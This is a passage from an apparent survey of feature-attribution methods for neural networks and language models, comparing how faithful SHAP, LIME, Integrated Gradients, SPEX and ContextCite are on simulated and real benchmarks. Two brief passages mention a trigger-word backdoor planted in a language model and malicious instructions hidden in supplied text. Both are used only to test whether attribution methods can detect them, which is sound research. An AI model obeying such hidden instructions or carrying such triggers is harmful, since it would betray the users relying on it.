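| Home equity credit | Curves | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
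| Home equity credit | Networks | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP does well partly because of how the test is designed. If SHAP replaces absent features without regard to the others, its exact scores for a sum of parts are the sums of its scores for each part, and the scores for each part add up to that part's output minus its average. The scores for a group of features therefore total the group's true contribution minus its average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back. Exact Shapley values computed this way would pass the test however strongly the features interacted, so SHAP's errors must come from approximation or from the comparison itself.

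The test also does not check how an explainer divides credit within a group. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), scores of 5 and −4 would pass. If every feature interacts with every other, there is only one group, and any complete attribution passes. Carmichael and Scheirer recognise this loophole and report a separate measure of how closely the features each score covers match those each part of the model uses.

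Some of the other explainers' errors come from differences in definition. Carmichael and Scheirer multiply LIME's coefficients by the feature values to get contributions, which is right for a straight line but not for a curve. For x² at x = 1, the slope is 2, so this conversion gives a contribution of 2, while the true contribution is 1. SHAPR assigns contributions to features that are correlated with the ones the model uses, which this test counts as an error. But the features in the 2,000 formulas were independent, so correlation cannot explain SHAPR's poor results there, and its estimates must also have been inaccurate.

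### Four kinds of attribution on simulated data

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, asked whether attributions for neural networks disagree because some are wrong or because they measure different things. They began by training a network on 2,000 examples from the formula

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

where X₂ follows a normal distribution with a mean of 2, and X₃ is uniform between −1 and 2. They sorted the methods into four groups. The table shows the scores that the first method named in each group would give to X₂ = 2 and X₃ = 2 if the network had learned the formula perfectly.

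| Group | Methods | Score for X₂ | Score for X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | Gradient, SmoothGrad | 1 | 4 |
| Fixed-reference | Gradient × input, layer-wise relevance propagation | 2 | 8 |
| Reference-based | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (average input as baseline) | 0 | 3.75 |
| Shapley-based | Expected gradients, DeepSHAP (many baselines from the data) | 0 | 3 |

X₂ contributes 2 relative to zero and nothing relative to its average, so both scores are correct. The score of 8 for X₃ overstates its contribution relative to zero, which is 4, because the slope is not constant.

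In the main simulations, Koenen and Wright used 12 features whose separate effects added up to the outcome. They repeated each setting 200 times and calculated the correlation between each feature's true effects and its attribution scores over 1,000 test inputs. Constant shifts and changes of scale don't affect this correlation, so two methods can both achieve a perfect correlation even if they use different baselines.

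When numerical features were rescaled to mean zero and standard deviation one, the reference-based and Shapley-based methods tracked the true effects closely, whether the effects were linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous. Gradient × input did well on linear effects but worse on the others. The gradient and SmoothGrad did badly even on linear effects, because a linear effect has a constant slope and the small variations in the network's gradient are unrelated to the feature's contribution.

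Preprocessing mattered most for methods that use zero as the baseline. If the inputs are not centred, zero may be an unusual value, and these methods became less accurate as the effects became more complicated. Numbering the categories of a categorical feature had a similar effect, while giving each category its own yes-or-no column worked well. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT regained accuracy when the baseline was the average input.

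The methods performed differently when the task was to identify which features mattered at all. Koenen and Wright simulated 20 features, only ten of which affected the outcome, and checked whether those ten had the largest scores. The gradient was nearly perfect for linear effects and categorical features, although it had failed to recover the contributions at single inputs. Integrated Gradients with an average baseline did worse than the Shapley-based methods, although they had been similarly accurate for single inputs. One likely reason is that an average baseline gives an important feature a score near zero whenever its value is close to average.

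Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement between attribution methods. This is convincing for their simulations, but the simulated data had no interactions or correlated features, and a single score per feature is least adequate when those are present. Recovering a feature's contribution is also different from predicting what happens when the feature changes. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance at such predictions.

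### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

When features interact, a model's formula does not determine the correct scores. Occlusion and Shapley values, for example, score x₁·x₂ differently. A benchmark has to choose one answer as correct, and this choice favours some methods.

One of Lee and colleagues' handcrafted networks has a yes-or-no feature that determines which of two weights applies to a continuous feature. Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.000, and a sampling estimate of Shapley values had an error of 0.073. Both methods are complete, so with the same baseline their attributions add up to the same total and differ only in how they divide it. The benchmark's true attributions happen to match the division that Integrated Gradients makes. On another network, in which one feature cancels the effect of another, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 and the Shapley estimate had an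 error of 0.055.

The error of Integrated Gradients fell to 0.060 on networks trained to imitate the cancelling network. Lee and colleagues suggest that the trained networks spread the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients were zero. The path Integrated Gradients follows may also matter, because it passes through inputs where the cancelling feature is between 0 and 1. The data contain no such inputs, so training does not force the trained networks to match the original there.

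Other benchmarks define the correct attributions differently. For non-linear data, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) multiplies each feature by the slope of the true scoring function and rescales the results. For x₁² + x₂ at (1, 1), this gives x₁ two thirds of the credit and x₂ one third, although each term contributes 1. Under this definition, gradient × input would get a perfect score on a perfectly trained model, but Integrated Gradients would not.

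Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the true importance of part of an input as the change in the model's output when they remove that part. Their inputs are artificial birds made of parts such as wings and a tail, shown as silhouettes or as outlines converted to a series of numbers. Because the training data include birds with missing parts, removing a part does not produce an input unlike the training data, as it can in deletion tests on ordinary images.

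For tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compute the ground-truth attribution by lowering one feature by a hundredth of its range, which makes it close to a sensitivity score. The labels in their test depend on a weighted sum that includes 0.5·sin(πx₁/2). Lowering x₁ from 1 to 0.99 changes this term by 0.00006, while lowering it to 0 changes it by 0.5. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline measures the larger change. The paper reports significant limitations in the nine methods tested, but some of the error on tabular data may come from this mismatch.

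Scores for pairs of features reduce the need for such choices. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) extends Integrated Gradients to pairs and tests it on a model fitted to 500 noisy examples of

f(x) = 3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈

The pair scores matched the interactions in the formula. An ordinary attribution would have to divide each product among its features.

### From small models to large ones

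Models with known workings are usually small. The networks Lee and colleagues trained on tabular data had three hidden layers of 100 units, and Carmichael and Scheirer shrank their digit images to 12 by 10 pixels. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that an explainer that fails on an additive model should not be expected to succeed on a network with more interactions. That is reasonable if the failure is real and not a difference in definition. Success on a small model is weaker evidence, because a large trained network may combine many behaviours that these tests examine one at a time. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on handcrafted networks may not carry over to real ones.

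They also trained a larger model, a language model with about a billion parameters, to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word, and measured how much of the total attribution fell on that word. In the version that followed this rule most reliably, the share was 100% for removing words one at a time, 67% for sampled Shapley values, 37% for LIME, 14% for KernelSHAP and 4% for Integrated Gradients. In the less reliable version, no method exceeded 8%. The correct attribution is known only for prompts that contain the trigger, and the experiment does not show whether the same methods would correctly explain the model's ordinary responses.

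### What averaging loses

People often describe a whole model by averaging attributions over many inputs, usually by taking the mean absolute SHAP value of each feature. Some researchers do the same for features inside language models. A simple model shows that this average can hide information.

Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, where each feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. If only one feature is known, the expected output is zero, so the two features share the output equally. Each Shapley value is therefore x₁·x₂/2, which is +½ when the features are equal and −½ when they differ. Its average is 0 and its mean absolute value is 0.5.

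The additive model 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ gives the same two figures, because its Shapley values are x₁/2 and x₂/2. But raising x₁ from −1 to +1 always raises the additive model's output by 1, while it raises the product's output by 2 when x₂ is +1 and lowers it by 2 when x₂ is −1. In both models, the scores for x₁ are +½ half of the time and −½ the other half, so no summary of these scores alone can distinguish the models.

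Plotting the scores for x₁ against its value distinguishes the additive model from the product. In the additive model, x₁ = 1 always gets a score of +½, while in the product it gets +½ or −½ depending on x₂. Averaging the scores at each value of x₁ would turn the product's plot into a flat line at zero.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measure this loss by trying to rebuild a model's predictions from its explanations. They average the scores at each value of a feature to make a curve, add up the curves for all the features, and compare the total with the model's output on new data. The total explains all of the variation in the additive model's output, but for the product it is zero everywhere and explains none. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible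 additive summary, and any variation it misses comes from interactions. This does not hold when features depend on each other. On 13 real data sets, 48% of the results for other methods exceeded the limit that would apply if features were independent.

They also damaged explanations by shuffling the values along each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong feature values. Infidelity did not reliably detect this damage, and two common measures of simplicity scored the damaged version better than the original.

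### Averages in practice

For *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers, all of whom used mean absolute scores somewhere in their work. They then compared the mean absolute score with three other summaries: the full range of a feature's scores, the range without the top and bottom 5%, and how often the feature was among the three most important for an input.

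One model, trained on the Adult data from the United States census, predicted whether a person earns at least 50,000 dollars. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute attribution score, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower average, 0.43, but were in the top three for 34%. Capital loss ranked eighth by average but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. A second model used NHANES, a health survey, to predict the risk of death. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range of scores, but only the white cell count still ranked highly when extreme scores were excluded.

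Seven of the developers then saw all four summaries for one of the models. Five said they would investigate features on which the summaries disagreed. One found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which probably reflected missing or mistyped values. The developers became less certain that they understood the model, as the researchers had hoped, but they worried about how long the comparison would take. None of the four summaries would reveal the interaction in x₁·x₂, because each uses only the sizes or the spread of the scores.

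### Grouping similar explanations

An alternative to a single average is to look for groups of inputs with similar explanations. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, proposed a method that works in three steps:

1. Remove the signs from each attribution and rescale the scores to sum to 1.
2. Measure how much the feature rankings of each pair of attributions differ, with more weight on features that have large scores.
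3. Divide the attributions into a chosen number of clusters, and describe each cluster by its most central member.

One experiment clustered inputs by their attribution scores, using simulated data in which only feature A predicted the class for half of the examples and only feature B did for the rest. With LIME scores for 2,000 test inputs, the method found one cluster of 953 inputs, for which LIME assigned 93% of the importance to A, and another of 1,047, for which it assigned 95% to B. Averaging the scores over all inputs would have made both features look about equally important for every input. With Integrated Gradients, however, the clusters contained 610 and 1,390 inputs, and their sizes varied greatly with the baseline. The network had only four hidden units, so the experiment is more a test of the clustering idea than evidence about modern networks.

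The method cannot detect that the effect of x₁ on x₁·x₂ reverses with the sign of x₂. If the attributions are unsigned, every input has the same one, half to each feature. Keeping the signs would give two clusters, one where the features are equal and one where they differ. But the first cluster would contain both (1, 1), where the output rises with x₁, and (−1, −1), where it falls. Separating these two inputs requires grouping by the value of x₂.

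*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) instead gives each feature two scores for each prediction. The standalone effect is the average change in output when the feature's value is placed in other examples from the data. The in-context effect is the average change in output when values from other examples replace the feature's value in the input being explained. For x₁ in the product, the standalone effect is always 0 and the in-context effect is +1 or −1, so x₁ affects the output only in combination with the other feature.

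Oh uses these effects to label each feature's role, for instance as amplified, made redundant or reversed by the other features. On models trained on simulated data, the labels agreed with the logic that generated the data in 95% of cases. On eight real data sets, 45% to 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking had a large standalone effect, and the part of its effect due to interaction changed sign at a body-mass index of 30.

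## Studies of language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. An input attribution scores each token of the prompt, or each sentence or passage if the prompt is long. The output it explains must be a single number. For a model that classifies film reviews, this can be the logit of the positive class. For a model that writes answers, researchers usually take the probability of the original answer, or its logarithm, and measure how it changes when they alter the prompt.

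A word in a prompt cannot be changed by one per cent, as a blood-pressure reading can, so the usual perturbations delete a token or replace it with a placeholder. A single such change can reverse the prediction. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Her acting never fails to impress", where masking "never" changes the score from positive to negative.

A language model first converts each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and a gradient describes the effect of small changes to those numbers. But a slightly altered embedding generally matches no token. Replacing one token with another changes the embedding by a larger amount, and the error of a gradient-based estimate can grow with the square of the distance between the two embeddings. This may be part of the reason why removing words one at a time identified the trigger far better than Integrated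 Gradients did in the trigger-word test in the previous section.

### A matrix that is exact for one prompt

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025), originally titled *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, shows that a matrix can reproduce a language model's output almost exactly for one prompt. The method works because each non-linear step in these models multiplies or divides a linear function of the input by another quantity that depends on the input. In normalisation this quantity is the divisor, and in attention it is the weights, as the first section explained. In the activation step it is a gate, which is sigmoid(x) in the Swish function, x·sigmoid(x).

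Golden instructs the software to treat the divisors, gates and attention weights as constants when it computes gradients, fixed at their values for the prompt. Programmers call this detaching them. The model's output stays the same, but the remaining path from input to output is linear. It has no constant terms either, because many open models use linear layers without biases. The detached gradients therefore form one matrix Jᵢ for each token, and

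y = Σ Jᵢ·xᵢ

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i and y is the output vector from which the model derives its next-token probabilities.

The standard deviation of the reconstruction error was about a millionth of the output's standard deviation in 32-bit arithmetic, and about a thousandth in 16-bit arithmetic. One would expect errors of this size from rounding. Golden demonstrated the method on six families of open models, with up to 70 billion parameters.

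The ordinary Jacobian, which is the matrix of ordinary gradients, does not reproduce the output when multiplied by the input. The Swish function shows the difference. At x = 1 the output is 0.731 and the gate is also 0.731, so the detached gradient times the input gives exactly the right answer. The ordinary gradient is 0.928, because it includes the effect of x on the gate, and multiplying it by the input gives 0.928. The table compares the detached gradient with the usual linear prediction from the ordinary gradient:

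| Input | Swish | Detached gradient × input | Output at 1 plus ordinary gradient × change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1.1 | 0.825 | 0.804 | 0.824 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.462 | 1.659 |

The detached version and the ordinary gradient are both exact at x = 1, but at x = 1.1 the detached version has an error of 0.021 and the ordinary gradient 0.0015. The detached matrix divides the output for the current prompt among the inputs, as a contribution score does, while the ordinary Jacobian describes how the output would respond to small changes in the input.

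Being exact at one input is a weak requirement. If x is the list of all the embeddings in the prompt and y is the model's output, the matrix y·xᵀ/‖x‖² also turns x into y, whatever function the model computes. Golden's matrix carries more information than this one because it follows the model's own components, but the size of the reconstruction error is not evidence of that.

The scores also depend on which factor one detaches. For the product x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), detaching either factor gives all the credit to the other. In attention, Golden detaches the weights and keeps the vectors they multiply. A word therefore gets no credit for directing the model's attention to another word, even if removing it would change the prediction.

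A different prompt changes the divisors, gates and attention weights throughout the network, which changes the matrices. Golden acknowledges that the match does not hold even for inputs close to the prompt, and that every sequence needs new matrices.

The matrices are also large. In Llama 3.2 3B, an embedding has 3,072 numbers, so each token's matrix has about 9.4 million entries. But a few directions account for most of each matrix's effect, which makes the matrices easier to interpret. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the model predicts "most". The main output directions correspond to tokens such as "most" and "one", and the main input directions to "bridge" and "Marin", among others with no clear relation to the prompt.

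### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, uses the same kind of freezing to trace the steps inside a model. The method first trains a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the outputs of the multi-layer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that process one token position at a time. The transcoder replaces the perceptrons and uses features that are easier for people to interpret. For a given prompt, the method then holds the attention patterns and normalisation divisors constant.

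With these fixed, each feature's input is a weighted sum of the activity of earlier features. These sums form an attribution graph, in which the points are features and each connection shows how much one feature contributed to another. Like Golden's matrices, the graph is linear only because the method holds some quantities constant, and it describes a single prompt. The paper demonstrates the method on simple behaviours of an 18-layer language model.

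A graph of this kind implies what switching off a feature would do, but the real effect can differ for two reasons. Switching off the feature may change where later layers attend, which the graph treats as fixed. The transcoder may also compute the right output in a different way from the model. For example, a transcoder that writes to several layers could learn to do in one step what the model does in two. Unless researchers have trained a model so that its attributions match interventions, they have to change the feature in the original model to learn the real effect. *Circuit Tracing* therefore develops validation tools alongside the graphs.

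### Additive scores for passages

A linear description that is exact at one prompt may fail on every altered version of it. The alternative is to give up exactness and fit a linear model to many altered prompts, as LIME does. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use this approach to find which parts of a supplied text led a language model to make a particular statement:

1. Split the text into sentences and delete a random selection, with every possible selection equally likely.
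2. Run the model on what remains and record the probability p of the original statement.
3. Repeat this for 32 or more selections, and convert each probability to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear model to the log-odds with LASSO, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero. The weights are the attribution scores.

Converting probabilities to log-odds can make effects additive that are not additive in probability. Suppose the odds of a statement are even without two passages, and each passage multiplies them by 10. The probability rises from 0.50 to 0.91 with one passage and to 0.99 with both, so the second passage appears to matter much less than the first. In log-odds, each passage adds 2.3.

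The method can use so few model runs only if most sentences are irrelevant. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the text had 98 sentences and the method used 32 runs, too few for an ordinary regression to determine 98 weights. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each one.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets: TyDi QA (answering questions about a Wikipedia article), HotpotQA (answering questions that require several documents) and CNN DailyMail (summarising news articles). Their main measure of accuracy was the linear datamodeling score. To calculate it, they deleted sentences at random several times and, each time, added up the scores of the remaining sentences. The measure is the rank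 correlation between these totals and the actual probabilities of the statement after each deletion.

ContextCite scored high on all three tasks with both models. With 32 runs, it matched or outperformed attention weights, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. Attention weights came close to it on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

In another test, the researchers hid malicious instructions in the text. When these instructions changed the response, ContextCite gave them the highest score more than 95% of the time. This is strong evidence that additive scores can identify a single dominant passage, but a passage that acts alone is also the easiest case for such scores.

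### Words that do not add up

Kang and colleagues argue that additive scores miss too much, and "never fails" shows why. Suppose the model's output is 2 with both words present, −2 with only one of them and 1 with neither. The best additive fit gives each word a score of +0.5:

| Words present | Output | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | 2 | 0.25 |
| Only "never" | −2 | −0.25 |
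| Only "fails" | −2 | −0.25 |
| Neither | 1 | −0.75 |

Both words look mildly positive, although either one alone makes the review negative. The additive fit explains only 4% of the variation in output. Kang and colleagues measure accuracy in this way, using

R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − f̄)²

where f is the model's output on a masked text, g is the explanation's prediction and f̄ is the average output. A perfect explanation scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

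Their method, SPEX, writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each set T of words that matters:

f = Σ F(T)·(−1)^(number of words in T that are present)

In the example, the constant term is −0.25, each word alone has a coefficient of −0.25, and the pair has a coefficient of 1.75. When every mask is equally likely, each term explains a share of the variation proportional to its squared coefficient. The two single words together explain 4%, and the pair explains 96%.

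A text of 1,000 words has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, too many to test one by one. SPEX chooses masks so that the terms fall into groups and each group contributes a single total. If a group contains only one large term, further masks change the sign of its total in a pattern that identifies the words involved. SPEX decodes the pattern with an error-correcting code, a technique from communications for recovering a message from a noisy signal. The method works only if a few terms account for most of the output.

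Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small classifier, and on two question-answering data sets, DROP and HotpotQA, with Llama-3.2-3B. DROP's questions require counting or arithmetic. The features were words for the reviews and DROP, and sentences for HotpotQA. The researchers checked every explanation on 10,000 random masks. In the table, LIME, SHAP and Banzhaf values are additive. A Banzhaf value is a feature's average effect over all combinations of the other features, which they estimated with a linear regression.

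| Data | Features in the text | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 8–15 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Reviews | 32–63 | 0.67 | 0.68 | −0.25 | 0.93 |
| Reviews | 256–511 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −6.77 | 0.76 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.46 | 0.48 | −0.23 | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.87 |
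| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 | 0.63 |

Interactions clearly matter, especially for answering questions. But SPEX's lead narrows as texts get longer, and its perfect score on the shortest reviews is less impressive because an 11-word review can be masked in only 2,048 ways. SPEX had a budget of about 16,000 model runs, enough to try them all.

SHAP's negative scores mean that its predictions were worse than a constant prediction. Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values have to sum to the output for the full text and are not designed to predict the output for masked texts. The outputs for half-masked long texts may also vary so little that even a small constant error is larger than the variation.

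SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for a prompt with 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large set of words interacts strongly, its smaller subsets usually matter too. When they listed the strongest interactions and removed one word from each, the remaining set was also on the list more than 80% of the time.

ProxySPEX trains boosted decision trees to imitate a language model's output on masked versions of one prompt, then extracts the interactions between inputs from the trees. Such trees are good at learning functions in which large interactions come with smaller ones among the same inputs. Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with an additive LASSO fit on reviews, DROP, HotpotQA and captioned images, using models of up to eight billion parameters. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful on average,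 and it kept improving as the number of runs grew, while the additive fit stopped improving. The method does worse when a large interaction occurs without its smaller ones, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that people find interactions harder to read than single scores.

In one example, Kang and colleagues compared SHAP and SPEX explanations with the effect of changing the prompt. They altered the trolley problem, a moral dilemma, so that the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The prompt ends by mentioning that pulling the lever may cause physical strain, and asks whether it is true that you should not pull it. Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SHAP assigned the strongest negative effects to words such as "pulling" and "lever", and positive effects to the words around them. SPEX found that many words in the last sentence individually had negative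 effects. Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, which agrees better with SPEX, although this is a single prompt.

### Why the two findings differ

Cohen-Wang and colleagues (ContextCite) and Kang and colleagues (SPEX) both use HotpotQA with sentences as features. Cohen-Wang and colleagues find that linear models are often quite faithful, but in Kang and colleagues' tests, LIME and Banzhaf values explain only 38% to 53% of the variation, and SHAP explains even less. The two studies use different language models, and ContextCite explains one sentence of a response at a time while SPEX explains the whole response. They also measure faithfulness differently, and the two measures would probably give different results even on the same explanations.

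The linear datamodeling score uses only ranks. Suppose the log-odds of an answer are 0 with neither of two passages, 1 with only the first, 2 with only the second and 20 with both. The best additive scores for the passages are 9.5 and 10.5. They rank all four cases correctly, so the linear datamodeling score is a perfect 1. But R² is 0.74, and the scores predict that removing the second passage with both present would lower the log-odds by 10.5, when it actually lowers them by 19.

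The scale of the output also matters. Kang and colleagues explain the average log-probability of the answer's tokens instead of the log-odds. In the earlier example, where each passage multiplies the odds by 10, an additive model fits the log-odds exactly but has an R² of only 0.78 for the log-probability of a one-token answer. Some of the interactions that SPEX finds may therefore come from the choice of scale.

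Additive scores may thus be enough to find the passages that matter and rank their effects, but not to predict how much the output will change. These two measures also don't show how well the scores predict the effects of small changes to a prompt, because both use random selections that keep each feature with a probability of one half. A test on a text of 100 sentences usually removes 40 to 60 of them, and the chance that it removes 20 or fewer is less than one in a billion.

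Both papers also report tests that remove only the features an explanation ranks as most influential. For ContextCite, these were the top one, three or five sentences. On long texts, removing the features that SPEX picked changed the output more than removing those that additive methods picked. Such tests show whether a method finds influential features, but not whether its scores predict the size of the change. A user can measure the effect of removing one sentence by running the model without it.

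### SHAP on features inside a model

Attribution methods can also score features inside a language model instead of words in its prompt. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of many features, few of which are active at once. People can often recognise what a feature responds to. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested whether SHAP scores for these features match the effect of switching them off, and whether scores for a single sentence match it better than averaged scores do.

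One study used GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features applied to the model's seventh layer. It trained two probes (classifiers), one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. It then used SHAP to explain the probes' outputs.

For each of 100 sentences, they selected the 20 features with the largest scores for that sentence and the 20 with the largest average scores. They switched off each feature and measured how much the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The table shows the average rank correlation between these scores and effects. The "importance" correlation uses only the sizes of the scores and effects, while the "direction" correlation also uses their signs.

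| Features compared | Measure | Probe | Per-sentence scores | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selected | Importance | Linear | 0.41 | −0.27 |
| All selected | Importance | Network | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| All selected | Direction | Linear | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| All selected | Direction | Network | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Active only | Importance | Linear | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Active only | Importance | Network | 0.08 | 0.37 |
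| Active only | Direction | Linear | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Active only | Direction | Network | 0.09 | −0.44 |

Per-sentence scores did better than averaged scores on both measures when the comparison included all the selected features. But many features with high average scores were inactive in a given sentence, so switching them off had no effect. The averaged scores wrongly implied an effect for these features, while the per-sentence scores reflected which features were active. When the comparison included only active features, the per-sentence scores no longer did better on importance. For the network probe, the averaged scores did better, perhaps because an average shows which features matter consistently.

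The advantage for direction persisted under this control, and Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction. This is partly because their averages, unlike the mean absolute values common for tabular models, keep the signs, so positive and negative scores cancel.

As in any linear model, the linear probe's SHAP score for a feature is the feature's weight times its activity minus its average activity in a set of background sentences. Suppose the weight is 2 and the background average is 0.10. A sentence in which the feature has an activity of 1 gets a score of 2 × (1 − 0.10) = 1.8. If the feature's average activity in the test sentences happens to be 0.09, its average score over those sentences is −0.02, and the sign of that average depends on a chance difference between two samples of similar sentences.

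A separate test supports this explanation. When the researchers increased the activity of 116 features, the linear probe's weights correlated at 0.41 with the direction of the effects, compared with −0.05 for averaged SHAP scores. Per-sentence scores may match the direction of effects better mainly because, for an active feature, they usually have the same sign as the weight.

Even the per-sentence scores predicted direction only weakly, possibly because SHAP explained the probe, while the intervention measured effects on the language model. A feature can help a probe recognise a positive review without influencing which word the model writes next. Agreement between attribution methods did not help identify the right features either. For the network probe, the rankings from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but most of their correlations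 with measured effects were not statistically significant.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to create cases with a known cause. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, a feature whose activity had changed scored higher than a randomly chosen one 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the figure was 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance. They suggest this is because a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that the deleted word's features are no longer active, so they contribute little to the prediction that SHAP explains.

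### Where local models of a response fail

Rewriting a prompt changes many words at once, even if the task stays the same. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when such rewrites turn a language model's right answer into a wrong one, and whether gradients at the model's internal layers can explain this. They tested Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers. Of 2,394 rewrites of multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly, 193 (8%) led to a wrong answer.

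Their first approach used a linear approximation halfway through the model. The margin mⱼ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of wrong answer j. Let gⱼ be the gradient of this margin at layer 32, and δ the change that the rewrite causes in the internal state at the last token. The approximation predicts a wrong answer when

R = max over j of ( −gⱼ·δ / mⱼ )

exceeds 1. For example, if the margin is 2 and the gradient predicts a fall of 0.5, R is 0.25 and the answer should stay right.

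R almost never exceeded 1, so the approximation missed nearly all of the failures. R also ranked the rewrites poorly by risk. A rewrite that caused a failure had a higher R than one that did not 68% of the time. The original margin alone, which contains no information about the rewrite, ranked such pairs correctly 87% of the time. Adding the size of δ at layer 52 and its growth over the next two layers raised this to 95%. What the later layers did to the change therefore contributed substantially to the approximation's failure.

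Hu and colleagues then tested a gradient much closer to the output. They used 601 pairs of original and rewritten prompts, based on 213 questions from ReClor, a reading-comprehension data set. In the run on the original prompt, they replaced the last token's state at layer 54 with its state from the rewritten prompt. They compared the resulting change in margin with the gradient's prediction and with the effect of rewriting the whole prompt.

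| Quantity | Average size, in logits |
|---|---|
| Effect of rewriting the whole prompt | 1.15 |
| Effect of replacing the one state | 0.90 |
| Error of the gradient in predicting the replacement's effect | 0.18 |
| Error after averaging the gradient along the path | 0.13 |
| Gap between the replacement's effect and the whole rewrite's effect | 0.39 |

The gradient's error was about a fifth of the average effect it was predicting, although only ten remaining layers could make the response non-linear. Averaging the gradient between the two states, as Integrated Gradients does, reduced the error by 26%. In exact arithmetic, it would have removed the error. Doubling the number of steps changed the result by less than 0.002, so using too few steps cannot explain the remaining error of 0.13. Rounding is a more likely cause, because the 16-bit format used can represent numbers between 16 and 32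 only as multiples of 0.125. Rounding may also have caused some of the gradient's original error.

The largest discrepancy, 0.39, arises because a rewrite also changes the states of all the other tokens, which can still affect later layers through attention. It is unrelated to how well the gradient predicts the replacement. The effect of the other tokens is large even over two layers. When Hu and colleagues replaced only the last token's state at layer 52 and let the model continue, the change at layer 54 differed from the change under the full rewrite by an average of 48%.

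The failures also depended on the order of the answer options. In a later experiment, Hu and colleagues presented the options in four orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure in at least one order, 28 did so in only one, and none did so in all four. An explanation of why a rewrite caused an error may therefore not hold when the same options are reordered.

Gradients predicted the sign of an effect more reliably than these errors might suggest. In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues added a hint towards a particular answer and kept the model's written reasoning fixed. The gradient correctly predicted whether replacing internal states would raise or lower the probability of that answer for 73 of 82 questions (89%). However, they chose this measure after seeing the results, and their original prediction that the average effect would be positive failed.

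## Experiments that train networks to be smoother or more nearly linear

Most of the experiments so far tested attributions without changing the model. A stronger test is to vary the non-linearity itself. If non-linearity makes attributions unreliable, a network trained to be more nearly linear should have more reliable ones, given the same data and explainer. The network also has to stay accurate, because a model that always returns the same output is useless even though it is easy to explain.

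What such an experiment shows depends on whether the researchers measure local fidelity or only stability.

### Training for local fidelity

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, ran the most direct test, because they trained networks for local fidelity and then measured it. Their method, ExpO, adds a penalty to the training loss:

1. Draw noisy copies of a training input.
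2. Run the network on the copies and fit a linear function to its outputs.
3. Multiply the mean squared error of the fit by a chosen weight, and add it to the loss.

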